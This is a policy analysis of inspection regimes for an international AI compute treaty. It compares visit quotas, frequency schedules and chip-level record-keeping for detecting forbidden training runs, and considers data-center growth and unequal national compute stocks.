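Hosts would want to limit how many visits could accumulate. The inspectorate would also need a safeguard against using its visits too early, particularly if a treaty pooled them over several years, as Wiesner proposed for the test ban. A pool of 90 visits over five years, with at most 25 in any one year, could run out after a little more than three and a half years. The state would then have no routine inspections for well over a year, which is far worse than a December without them. Drafters could prevent this by reserving a minimum number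 of visits for each year, perhaps ten, and letting inspectors move only the rest between years.

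## Finding a training run afterwards from records

Suppose a data center with 200,000 H100s trains a model for seven hours. At 40 percent of full speed, it would perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Twelve random visits a year would have about a 1 percent chance of catching the run in progress. But if the chips kept a record of the run until the next visit, inspectors could find it then, however short it was. Longer gaps between visits would only delay the discovery.

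A useful record has to identify a training run and still be small enough to store for months. Raw data are far too bulky. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that a device copying everything that chips send each other would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a much more compact record. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

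### What chips and operators would record

A model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a share of the weights. In Shavit's scheme, about once every ten days, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and copies its share of the weights to the operator's storage. The firmware also computes a hash of those weights, a short code that works as a fingerprint because finding other data with the same hash is impractical. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can change, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.

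These snapshots have to come at random times. If an operator knew when the next one was due, it could load harmless weights just beforehand.

The operator keeps a training transcript for every run. It contains the training data in order, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. The operator initially gives inspectors only hashes of the transcript, so the data and code stay secret. Even small runs need a transcript, because inspectors cannot tell from a few weights whether they came from a small model or a forbidden one.

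Inspectors then draw chips at random from a registry of all the state's chips. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for physical signs of tampering. The operator has to match every snapshot to a transcript. As in the sensor method described earlier, inspectors then rerun parts of the job on a trusted cluster, though hardware noise makes the resulting weights differ slightly. A genuine transcript shows how much compute the run used. Shavit would treat an operator's refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

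An operator might declare one long run as ten short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. But developers often have good reasons to continue training an existing model, so a treaty would presumably have to allow this and add the new compute to the compute already used to train the model.

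### The formula for the number of chips

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips that inspectors must sample in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips sampled in each monitoring period | To be found |
| p | Chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run in FLOP | 1.27 × 10^26 |
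| a | FLOP that one chip can perform per day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100 at full speed) |
| T | Length of the run in days | 365 |
| C | Chips in the state's stock | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period in days | 30 |

The run needs about 1.47 million chip-days (H/a), which is 4,030 chips working for a year, or 4 percent of the stock. A chip has a 95 percent chance of logging at least one snapshot in 30 days (1 − e^−3), so each random draw has about a 3.8 percent chance of finding a chip that holds evidence. After 59 draws, the chance of missing every such chip is 10 percent. Spread over a year, that is about five chips a month, close to the 60 a year in Shavit's table.

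The length of the run has little effect on the chance of detecting it. If the state finished in 30 days, it would need 49,000 chips, almost half its stock, and inspectors would need about 45 samples a year under the formula. If it used fewer chips for longer, inspectors would have more chances to sample one of them before the run ended. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to 100 times its length would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5 percent.

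Finishing the run faster does not help the operator hide it either. The total number of snapshots depends on chip-days, so using more chips for less time spreads the same number of snapshots over more chips. In the seven-hour run, about 2,900 of the 200,000 chips would log a snapshot in the second half, after the run had passed the limit. If the operator did that half of the work on 965 chips over 30 days, only about 920 chips would hold evidence.

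The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H, twice the limit. A snapshot from before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped in time, and a run that ends just past the limit leaves almost no later snapshots. To extend the guarantee to every run of 10^26 FLOP or more, drafters would have to set H to half that figure, which would roughly double the sample.

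### Why the sample grows with the chip stock

A state with 10 million chips could hide the same 4,030 chips in a stock 100 times larger. Each draw would be 100 times less likely to find one, so inspectors would need about 6,020 samples a year. In both cases, they would check about 0.06 percent of the stock. These are some of the results in Shavit's table, all for a 90 percent chance of detection:

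| Size of run in FLOP | Samples a year from 100,000 chips | Samples a year from 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

This differs from the search for missing chips described earlier, in which 300 checks would probably reveal that 1 percent of a site's chips were gone. That number barely changes with the size of the site, because 1 percent of a larger site is more chips. A forbidden training run needs a certain amount of compute however many other chips the state owns, so it takes up a smaller share of the total when the state owns more.

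This is good evidence for scaling inspections by capacity, at least when inspectors rely on chip records. If the stock grew from 100,000 to 10 million chips, a square-root rule like the one the IAEA uses for large stocks of sensitive material would raise the sample only from 60 to 600. The chance of catching the run would fall from 90 percent to about 20 percent.

If a training run were split across linked sites, each chip would still log its own snapshots, so inspectors would not need to know which data centers were working together. Shavit warns that a government could make several companies each contribute a small part of their chips. Inspectors would then have to sample from all those companies' chips as a single pool, and ideally from all the chips in the world.

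### Chips are not visits

Inspecting a sample of 60 chips could take as many as 60 data center visits, one if all the chips were in the same building, or none if the chips were shipped to inspectors. AI chips usually sit in servers that technicians can remove fairly easily, so Shavit suggests that a state could take out sensitive parts such as storage and send the selected servers to a neutral inspection site. Governments that do not want foreign officials in their data centers might prefer this. A treaty with a quota would have to specify whether a shipment of servers counts as an inspection.

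If inspectors travel to the chips instead, the number of visits depends mainly on how often they draw a sample. The table applies Shavit's formula to State A for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, treating all its chips as H100s and assuming that chips stay at the same site:

| Draws per year | Chips in each draw | Sites visited for each draw | Visits per year | Longest wait for the next draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
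| 12 | 92 | 25 | 300 | 1 month |
| 4 | 264 | 36 | 145 | 3 months |
| 1 | 1,056 | 54 | 54 | 12 months |

Inspectors check about the same number of chips a year in all three cases, but monthly draws need more than five times as many visits as a single annual draw. The extra visits mostly lead to earlier detection. An annual quota of 18 visits would not be enough for even one national draw without moving chips, while a quota of 180 would be enough for one every three months.

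### The estimate of 232 inspectors

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor for forbidden training worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its completion, inspectors would need to take roughly 232,000 chip samples a year. Each inspector would check 1,000 chips a year, preferably at a central location. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

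The rate of 1,000 chips is an assumption. It means checking four or five chips every working day, which seems easy if inspectors are reading serial numbers and stored hashes but may be optimistic if they have to look for tampering by an intelligence agency. The total also leaves out the people who would run the trusted clusters and compare transcripts.

The compute limit affects staffing even more. At 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors. State A alone would need about 141,000 chip samples a year and 141 people to check them, more than the 120 needed to station two resident inspectors at each of its 60 data centers. Random sampling therefore needs far fewer people than permanent inspectors under a high limit, but loses that advantage under a very low one.

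### What has changed since 2023

Shavit's figure of 10 million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, to allow for several years of growth. Growth has probably used up that allowance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023, although many were slower than an H100. At that rate, Nvidia alone would add 10 million in two and a half years, and its sales have grown rapidly since.

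Faster chips have the same effect as more chips, because a violator needs fewer of them for the same run. The staffing estimate therefore depends on total capacity, which Shavit put at 30 million H100-equivalents. If the total reached 100 million, enforcing the same limit would take about 770 inspectors. That would still be affordable, so growth in the chip stock is not a strong objection to the scheme.

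The stronger objection is that the records may not be trustworthy. The firmware has to locate the weights in a chip's memory, and different programs store them in different places. Chips also run weather models and other software that has no weights to log. Shavit concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until somebody found a reliable way to tell these workloads apart. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed as an open problem how to identify code, weights and data that an operator had disguised.

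Forged transcripts are another weakness. Researchers had fooled an early method of checking training histories before Shavit wrote, and a government cheating on a treaty would be more capable. It would know the real history of its run and might spend more on the forgery than on the original training. Shavit left a secure method for future research, and according to Ansari, there was still no working prototype by April 2026.

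The chips are also vulnerable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges the security features in current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. It cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in similar Intel and AMD features in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

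Ansari argues that security is good enough if tampering leaves visible evidence, because even a government with specialised laboratories would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Random inspections suit this standard well, since a run on 4,030 chips would give inspectors 4,030 chances to find a damaged one. They would help much less against a backdoor that the designer or factory had put into every chip.

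A secure recorder beside the chip could avoid some of these problems. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Ansari found that such devices, too, still needed research in 2026. He cites an estimate that mechanisms built into the chips would take another four years to go from development to widespread use, so the first inspectors under a treaty might find no such records.

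### When late detection is useful

Nobody can undo a training run. Shavit points out that people could copy the finished weights without detection and run the model on consumer hardware. If the treaty was meant to stop anyone from training a model that could help terrorists build a weapon, finding the run six weeks later might be too late.

Discovering a training run late is more useful when the danger comes from what the state does after the run. Using a model at scale takes many chips, and those chips would also log snapshots of its weights, so the inspectorate would have more chances to detect it. Other parties could also demand that the state stop using the model, or prevent it from training a successor. They would be in a much weaker position if the first model had already given the state a decisive military advantage.

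Late detection can also deter a violation. A government that expects inspectors to find its run within a month has to consider sanctions, new export controls or the collapse of the treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists these among the possible responses, along with cyber and military attacks. But this deterrent works only if the penalties would still hurt the government after the model exists.

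Evidence from records may also be ambiguous. A matching transcript is strong proof, but a missing one could mean that the operator destroyed it or that a storage system failed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking for clarification first, then investigating further or demanding a temporary pause at the cluster. Each step takes time, so the parties might not respond until weeks after inspectors find the evidence.

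Shavit proposes setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the limit and sampling continuously, to catch a violation before it is complete. A threshold at a quarter of the limit would require about four times as many samples. This method could work for a run that lasts several months, but it would not stop the seven-hour run, which would end before anyone had read the first hash.

### Reaching the records in time

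If records persist, a state gains much less by waiting to train until the year's last visit is over. If it trained in December, inspectors could find the evidence in January. Operators also gain little from knowing the date of a visit if they cannot erase the records and do not know which chips inspectors will select. Regular visits are easy to evade when inspectors have to catch a run in progress, but they become attractive when records persist because they put a firm limit on the time between a run and the next inspection.

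Repeated visits also raise the chance of finding evidence. At Shavit's assumed rate, four inspectors could check about 36 chips in a two-day visit. One such visit after the seven-hour run would have roughly a 40 percent chance of finding an incriminating snapshot. Five monthly visits would have about a 93 percent chance, because the evidence would still be there each time.

A quota works if inspectors reach every important record before the operator may delete it and before the finding loses its value. With 18 visits a year, at least 42 of State A's sites would go unvisited, and if operators had to keep records for only 12 months, the records there could disappear without anybody having checked them. The table shows the longest wait between the end of a run and the next visit, assuming evenly spaced visits:

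| Rule in State A | Large site | Medium site | Small site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 visits, all sites in turn | 40 months | 40 months | 40 months |
| 18 visits, three to each large site | 4 months | No visit | No visit |
| 12-4-1 schedule | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |

A quota of 180 visits could match the last row, but only a minimum visit frequency would guarantee it. That guarantee matters more for finding runs afterwards than for catching them in progress.

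Operators have to keep records for at least as long as the longest permitted gap between visits. Hashes take almost no space, but a training transcript may contain many copies of the weights, each several terabytes in size. The operator has to keep them all until inspectors have finished, so a host that negotiates for fewer visits will pay for more storage. Chips also wear out, but if operators could scrap them between visits, a state could destroy the ones that held evidence. Drafters should therefore require inspectors to read a chip's log before the chip leaves the registry.

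A small quota would limit inspectors less if chips sent their signed hashes to a trusted server as they logged them. The inspectorate could then ask for a transcript within days, without visiting the site. Inspectors would still need to examine a random sample of chips for tampering, because an altered chip could send false hashes until someone checked it.

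## How each rule copes with rapid construction

State A has had the same 60 data centers in every example so far, but a real country with a large AI industry would keep opening new sites and enlarging old ones. A visit schedule that suited the country when it signed the treaty could be badly out of proportion three years later.

### How fast companies are building

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, and their power needs doubled. Each year, companies used 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast as the year before.

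Growth since then may have been quicker. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. That rate is based on only ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI simulated errors in its data, the results ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, and the site had no chips running in early September 2025.

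Growth in the number of sites is harder to measure. Epoch AI's database covered 13 data centers in November 2025 and 99 a year later, but much of that increase came from searching more places. Following one set of sites is more informative. Of those in Epoch AI's June 2026 table, one had at least 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, 11 did at the end of 2025, and 25 did by 11 June 2026. This probably exaggerates the trend, because Epoch AI concentrates on recent, very large projects, and its dates can be off by six months.

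Fourteen of those 25 sites passed 100,000 in 2026, and nine of them were already running with fewer chips at the end of 2025. Google's site at Pryor, for example, grew from about 18,000 H100-equivalents to 310,000 in seven months. If inspectors had visited it under a treaty in October, their findings might have been badly out of date by May.

Building from scratch takes longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that Colossus 2 reached 200 megawatts in six months, compared with around 15 months for other large clusters.

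Waits for utility power may slow construction. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor reports that they rose from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more. Epoch AI expected no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. But its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists five sites with more than 1,500 megawatts of planned capacity, all due for completion by 2028. Three are already operating: Colossus 2, Amazon's New Carlisle site and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

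### More sites or larger sites

Suppose State A and State B each double the number of sites in every class, so that State A has 120 sites and State B has 24. The chemical-industry formula in the table allows three visits plus 5 percent of declared sites.

| Rule | Visits a year in State A | Visits per site in State A | Visits a year in State B | Visits per site in State B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 18 | 18, unchanged | 0.3 falls to 0.15 | 18, unchanged | 1.5 falls to 0.75 |
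| 12-4-1 schedule | 180 rises to 360 | 3, unchanged | 35 rises to 70 | 2.9, unchanged |
| Chemical-industry formula | 6 rises to 9 | 0.1 falls to 0.075 | 3.6 rises to 4.2 | 0.3 falls to 0.175 |

Under the quota, inspectors who took State A's sites in turn would now visit each one every 80 months instead of every 40. The chemical-industry formula loses coverage more slowly because part of it grows with the number of sites.

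Now suppose State A opens no new sites but doubles the capacity of each one. The number of visits stays the same under all three rules, and no site crosses the 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalent threshold into a higher class. Coverage still looks adequate, but inspectors are much less likely to catch a forbidden run in progress, because a larger site finishes it sooner.

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 72 days on 200,000 H100s, and there is a 93 percent chance that at least one of 12 random visits a year falls within it. On 400,000 H100s the run takes 36 days and the chance drops to 71 percent. Bringing it back to 93 percent would take about 25 visits a year. At a site as large as Colossus 2, the run takes ten days, and 12 visits give a 28 percent chance. A frequency rule automatically adds visits when new sites open, but as sites get larger, it keeps the same chance of a visit during a run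 only if the visits per site also rise.

### Letting a quota grow

Drafters could keep visits per site from falling as a state builds more data centers by setting the quota at 0.3 visits per declared site. State A would receive the same 18 visits today and 36 when it has 120 sites. The host would still know its maximum number of visits, and before approving a new project it could work out how many visits the project would add.

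The parties could instead review the quota every year, but much depends on what happens when they disagree. If the quota stays at 18 until both sides agree to change it, the state that builds fastest gains from every failed meeting, and the argument over three inspections or seven shows how long such disagreements can last. It would be safer to let the quota rise by formula each year unless both sides agree otherwise. A yearly review may also be too slow by itself, since 14 sites in Epoch AI's table passed 100,000 H100-equivalents in less than six months.

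### An open-ended commitment

Under a frequency rule, by contrast, the total number of visits rises with the number of data centers. State A's legislature might approve a treaty expecting 180 visits a year and find a few years later that the country is hosting 360, without having been consulted about the increase. Supporters can reply that State A chose to build the extra data centers and that each site gets no more visits than before. The rule is fair to the operators in that respect, but the government still has to escort twice as many foreign teams.

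A limit on how fast the yearly number of visits can grow would help. If the total could rise by no more than a quarter each year, State A would host at most 225 visits in the first year after doubling its sites. Monthly visits to its 12 large sites would use 144 of them, leaving 81 for the other 108 sites. Inspectors would have to skip some small sites for a while, and the treaty should probably specify that small sites lose visits first.

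The inspectorate has made an open-ended commitment too. State A's 360 visits would need about 14 full-time inspectors instead of seven, which is manageable for one country. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors for the whole world, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note. An AI inspectorate that started at that size and had to double every year would need 800 inspectors after three years.

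They also warn that the chemical weapons inspectorate loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision, and an inspector who served seven years might have to learn new ones three to 14 times.

The inspectors' salaries would probably be affordable. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Paying all 14 inspectors $3 million a year, the top of the range for senior AI engineers, would cost about a thousandth of that. Finding people whom both governments trust, and training them before the buildings open, would be harder. Because construction is slow, an inspectorate usually has at least a year to hire after it sees a gigawatt site break ground, but it gets much less warning when an existing site adds chips.

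### Tiers that drift upwards

Under the 12-4-1 schedule, better chips can increase the number of required visits even if a state builds no new sites. Suppose State A keeps its 60 sites and the same number of chips but replaces them all with newer models, which become 1.6 times faster each year. After about three years, every site has four times its original capacity. The medium sites now have 120,000 H100-equivalents and count as large, while the small ones have 12,000 and count as medium. The schedule then requires 432 visits a year instead of 180. After seven and a half years, all 60 sites would be large and State A would host 720 visits a year.

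This is a fault if the treaty's FLOP limit rises as AI advances, because the extra visits are then mostly wasted. But if the limit stays the same, forbidden runs get shorter, so inspectors have good reason to come more often.

Pilz and colleagues used a moving threshold that could be a model for tiers. They counted a system only if, when it began operating, it had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance. A treaty with the same rule would have exempted sites below 1,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, when Colossus 1 had 100,000. By the end of November 2026, the threshold would have been 14,750. State A's 36 small sites would have dropped out of the schedule, although each could still complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in ten days. More efficient algorithms would make exempting such sites riskier.

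*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers some support for moving thresholds anyway. It says that preventing violations of a fixed size indefinitely is probably unviable, because chips become more plentiful and algorithms more efficient. It proposes that verification monitor the most advanced AI long enough for others to prepare defences. Slowing the growth of computing capacity, such as by restricting chip production, could extend that period, but the paper considers this costly.

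Relative tiers also make every country's schedule depend on one building. Between 27 and 30 November 2026, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 1,112,000 H100-equivalents to 1,475,000. The increase came from a database update rather than three days of construction. A threshold set at 1 percent of that estimate would have risen by a third, and a site with 13,000 H100-equivalents would have lost its visits. A technical body could avoid this by setting the tiers once a year from declared figures.

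### Counting sites, chips or capacity

Under either rule, the number of visits needs to scale with some quantity. The table compares three possibilities, starting from roughly 180 visits a year in State A and treating all the state's current chips as H100s.

| Basis for the number of visits | Twice as many sites | Same sites, twice as many chips | Same sites and number of chips, each twice as fast |
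|---|---|---|---|
| Three per site | 360 | 180 | 180 |
| One per 10,000 chips | 370 | 370 | 185 |
| One per 10,000 H100-equivalents | 370 | 370 | 370 |

Counting sites would encourage states to build fewer, larger campuses, or to declare several as one. Epoch AI, for example, generally treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as a single data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A state that negotiated the same definition could add buildings around an existing site without adding any visits. Inspectors would have fewer gates to watch, but forbidden runs also finish faster at larger sites.

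If the treaty set the number of visits in proportion to the number of chips, states would want fewer and faster chips. An operator that replaced ten old chips with four new ones, each three times as fast, would raise its capacity by 20 percent and cut its visits by 60 percent. It would also have a reason to report old chips as scrapped and keep using them.

A rule based on total capacity avoids both problems, but governments would argue over how to convert different chips to a common unit. Pilz and colleagues mainly report performance in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit arithmetic, and a new chip may improve more in one than in the other. States would favour whichever measure made their own chips look slower. Capacity is also the fastest-growing measure. If State A's total multiplied by 2.5 each year, as the capacity of the leading systems did, its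 185 visits would become about 2,900 after three years, or almost eight a day.

The right basis for setting the number of visits depends on how inspectors expect to find a violation. To catch runs in progress, they need more visits as sites multiply or get larger, so total visits have to grow roughly in line with capacity. If chips keep records that last until the next visit, inspectors need only reach each site on time. The treaty could then tie the number of visits to the number of sites, and the number of chips sampled to total capacity. Growth at an existing site would make inspections longer but not more frequent.

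### From groundbreaking to the first visit

Neither rule works for a new data center until the state declares it, and it is not obvious when a data center starts to exist. According to Epoch AI, some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when its computing clusters come online. In its own estimates, Epoch AI usually assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. The research firm SemiAnalysis also notes a lag between a working building and working chips. The arrival of the first AI chips is probably the best trigger for declaration under a treaty, since an empty building can't train anything and a chip registry would already record the delivery.

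Declarations also have to be frequent. Meta's site at Kuna had no computing capacity in mid-March 2026 and about 170,000 H100-equivalents by June, according to Epoch AI's table. If the United States had to update its declarations only once a year, in January, the site could have operated for seven months before anyone scheduled a visit. At 40 percent of full speed, it could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in 17 days. Exchanging data every six months, as under New START, would shorten the wait but still leave more than enough time for such a run.

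Late declarations are more tempting when each new site adds visits. Declaring Kuna seven months late would spare its owner about seven visits under the 12-4-1 schedule, but would not reduce the country's total under a fixed quota of 18. Drafters could remove this advantage by adding any missed visits to the following year. Hiding a large construction project would be difficult anyway, because low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days and the cooling equipment is conspicuous.

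A more ambitious solution is to start inspecting a site while it is being built. AI researchers seem to have written little about this, but nuclear safeguards provide a precedent. INFCIRC/153 requires states to give the IAEA a new facility's design information before nuclear material arrives, and it lets inspectors check it on site.

The case for doing the same with data centers is strong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats undeclared clusters inside known data centers as a separate problem from secret sites. A hidden room for such a cluster is much easier to find before the racks go in. Inspectors could trace power lines, cooling pipes and cables to neighboring buildings, then install cameras and seals. A new building also contains no model weights or customer data for a foreign inspector to steal. This advantage is weaker at sites that open in stages, where builders may be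 working next to a running cluster.

If State A built 60 new data centers in a year and inspectors visited each one twice during construction, they would make 120 visits, more than six times the quota of 18. Even if they went only to the six new large sites, they would use 12 of the 18 visits. A treaty with a small quota would have to exempt construction visits from the quota or restrict them to large sites.

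Plans also change after builders start work. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion in Abilene, Texas, according to Epoch AI, whose table now lists Microsoft as the owner and user. Declared plans would help the inspectorate hire people and schedule visits, but inspectors would still need to see the finished building.

The treaty could bar operators from switching on new chips until after that final visit. This would close the gap between construction and inspection, but it would give the inspectorate a great deal of power over the host's industry. A gigawatt of servers contains about $30 billion of hardware. If that hardware lasts five years, each month of waiting wastes about $500 million. Operators would reasonably insist on a deadline, perhaps two weeks, after which they could switch on the chips without an inspection.

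## How each rule treats states with unequal computing stocks

The first members of an AI treaty would probably include the United States and China, and the United States has several times as much computing capacity as China. Both governments would ask for equal treatment, but they could mean very different things by it.

### How capacity is divided

The newest national estimates come from customs records. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade records can show where the chips go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI computing capacity since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives an American share of 78 percent for the first half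 of 2026.

The records do not always agree. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

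An older method adds up known clusters. Epoch AI's May 2025 count using this method put about three-quarters of the world's capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in this data as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two separate estimates of China's computing stock, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the needs of Chinese AI models. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Although the estimates agree, ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right within an order of magnitude.

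If quotas were based on capacity, this uncertainty would lead to a dispute over how many visits each country should host. Epoch AI's customs shares imply that the United States has about seven times China's capacity, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16 to one. If the two countries shared 200 visits a year in proportion to capacity, China would host about 24 on the first estimate and 12 on the second.

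The number of inspections a state receives under a quota also depends on the unit used to set it. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the capacity, according to 何, because many of its chips are slower. Measured by power use, its share is around 11 percent, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. China would therefore prefer a quota based on capacity, and the United States would prefer one based on the number of chips.

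Declarations would resolve some of the uncertainty about computing stocks, but under a proportional quota, a state that declared more chips would face more inspections. At one visit a year for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, if China declared 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, it would receive 66 more visits a year and give the United States an inventory of the smuggled chips. China might not declare them without an amnesty.

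### Four meanings of equal treatment

Equal treatment could mean that each state hosts the same number of visits. It could also mean equal coverage (the same number of visits per declared site), equal burden (the same number of visits per unit of computing capacity), or equal assurance (the same chance that inspectors will find a violation of a given size in each state).

An annual quota of 18 visits per state gives State A and State B the same number of visits, but State B's sites get five times the coverage of State A's, and State B hosts about 5.4 times as many visits per unit of capacity. The 12-4-1 schedule nearly equalises coverage and burden, with about ten visits per 100,000 H100-equivalents in each state, but State A then hosts 180 visits and State B hosts 35.

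The table shows how many visits a year State A would have to host under each meaning of equality if State B has agreed to host 18. The last column gives the number for a state whose only data center is a campus with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's recent figure for Colossus 2.

| Meaning of equality | State A | State with one giant campus |
|---|---|---|
| Equal visits | 18 | 18 |
| Equal coverage | 90 | 1.5 |
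| Equal burden per unit of capacity | 98 | 78 |
| Equal assurance | 108 | 135 |

The last row assumes that inspectors want to catch a run of 10^26 FLOP in progress at one of a state's largest sites. Such a run takes 14 days at State B's large site, so if all 18 visits went there on random days, inspectors would have a 52 percent chance of catching it. State A has six sites of that size and needs 18 visits to each. The giant campus could finish the run in two days, so it needs the most visits of all, even though it is a single site.

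The last three meanings give similar answers for State A because it has more of everything. They give very different answers for the one-campus state, so drafters should not assume that equal coverage will give equal assurance. Real countries differ in this way. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, yet both would receive the same number of inspectors under equal coverage.

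Equal assurance also depends on how the treaty defines a violation. If 1 percent of chips were missing, 300 random checks would probably reveal it in either state, which is a reasonable argument for equal numbers of checks. But 1 percent is 3,410 H100-equivalents in State B and 18,480 in State A. Finding 3,410 missing from State A would take about 1,600 checks, if all the chips were H100s. If the treaty limits FLOP, the absolute number missing seems the better standard.

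### How each state might argue

Researchers who study AI treaties have written little about this dispute, so most of the arguments below are inferences from what each side would gain or lose.

State A could object that proportional visits expose it more than State B. If the two governments inspect each other directly, State B's officials would make 180 visits a year to State A's data centers under the 12-4-1 schedule, and State A's officials would make 35 in return. State A might also already be giving up more than State B. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists the loss of the American technological lead among the agreement's drawbacks. An American senator could fairly ask why the country that gives up its lead should also receive about five times as many visits.

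State B could reply that equal quotas protect its rival. With 18 visits, inspectors could cover all 12 of State B's sites but would miss at least 42 of State A's 60. State A chose to build those sites and could hide a violation in them. MIRI's draft supports part of this argument, because its goal is for the United States and China each to be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction. If both governments want the same confidence about each other, the one checking the larger stock needs more visits.

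State B also has reason to resist visits, because its one large site holds 59 percent of its capacity, whereas each of State A's large sites holds about 11 percent of State A's. A single visit could show a rival where most of State B's AI work takes place and how the operator has arranged it. State B might therefore want fewer visits per unit of capacity than State A, or a limit on what inspectors could see at that site.

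State A's best answer is that State B can do more than its capacity suggests. Despite the gap in computing power, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. State B's large site can also finish a run of 10^26 FLOP as quickly as any one of State A's sites. A purely proportional rule would treat a state with a fifth of the capacity as posing a fifth of the risk, which is not necessarily true.

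The arguments about assurance seem stronger than those about exposure, because a host can limit what inspectors see during a visit, while inspectors learn nothing from sites they do not visit.

### Data centers abroad

A company from one state may own a data center in a second and rent it to customers in a third. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But it notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and Pilz and colleagues warn that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

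Chinese companies rent a lot of capacity this way. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access to foreign data centers would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later. Three-quarters of those data centers are in Southeast Asia. If ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is right, that 24 percent is about 670,000, almost twice State B's stock.

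Suppose a company from State A owns a large data center in a country with ten other sites, and rents it to a company from State B. Each state has a quota of 18, and the treaty has to specify whose quota a visit uses:

| State whose quota the visit uses | Sites sharing the 18 visits | Average visits per site |
|---|---|---|
| Host | 11 | 1.6 |
| Owner's state (State A) | 61 | 0.3 |
| User's state (State B) | 13 | 1.4 |

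Under the 12-4-1 schedule, the same data center would get 12 visits a year in all three cases.

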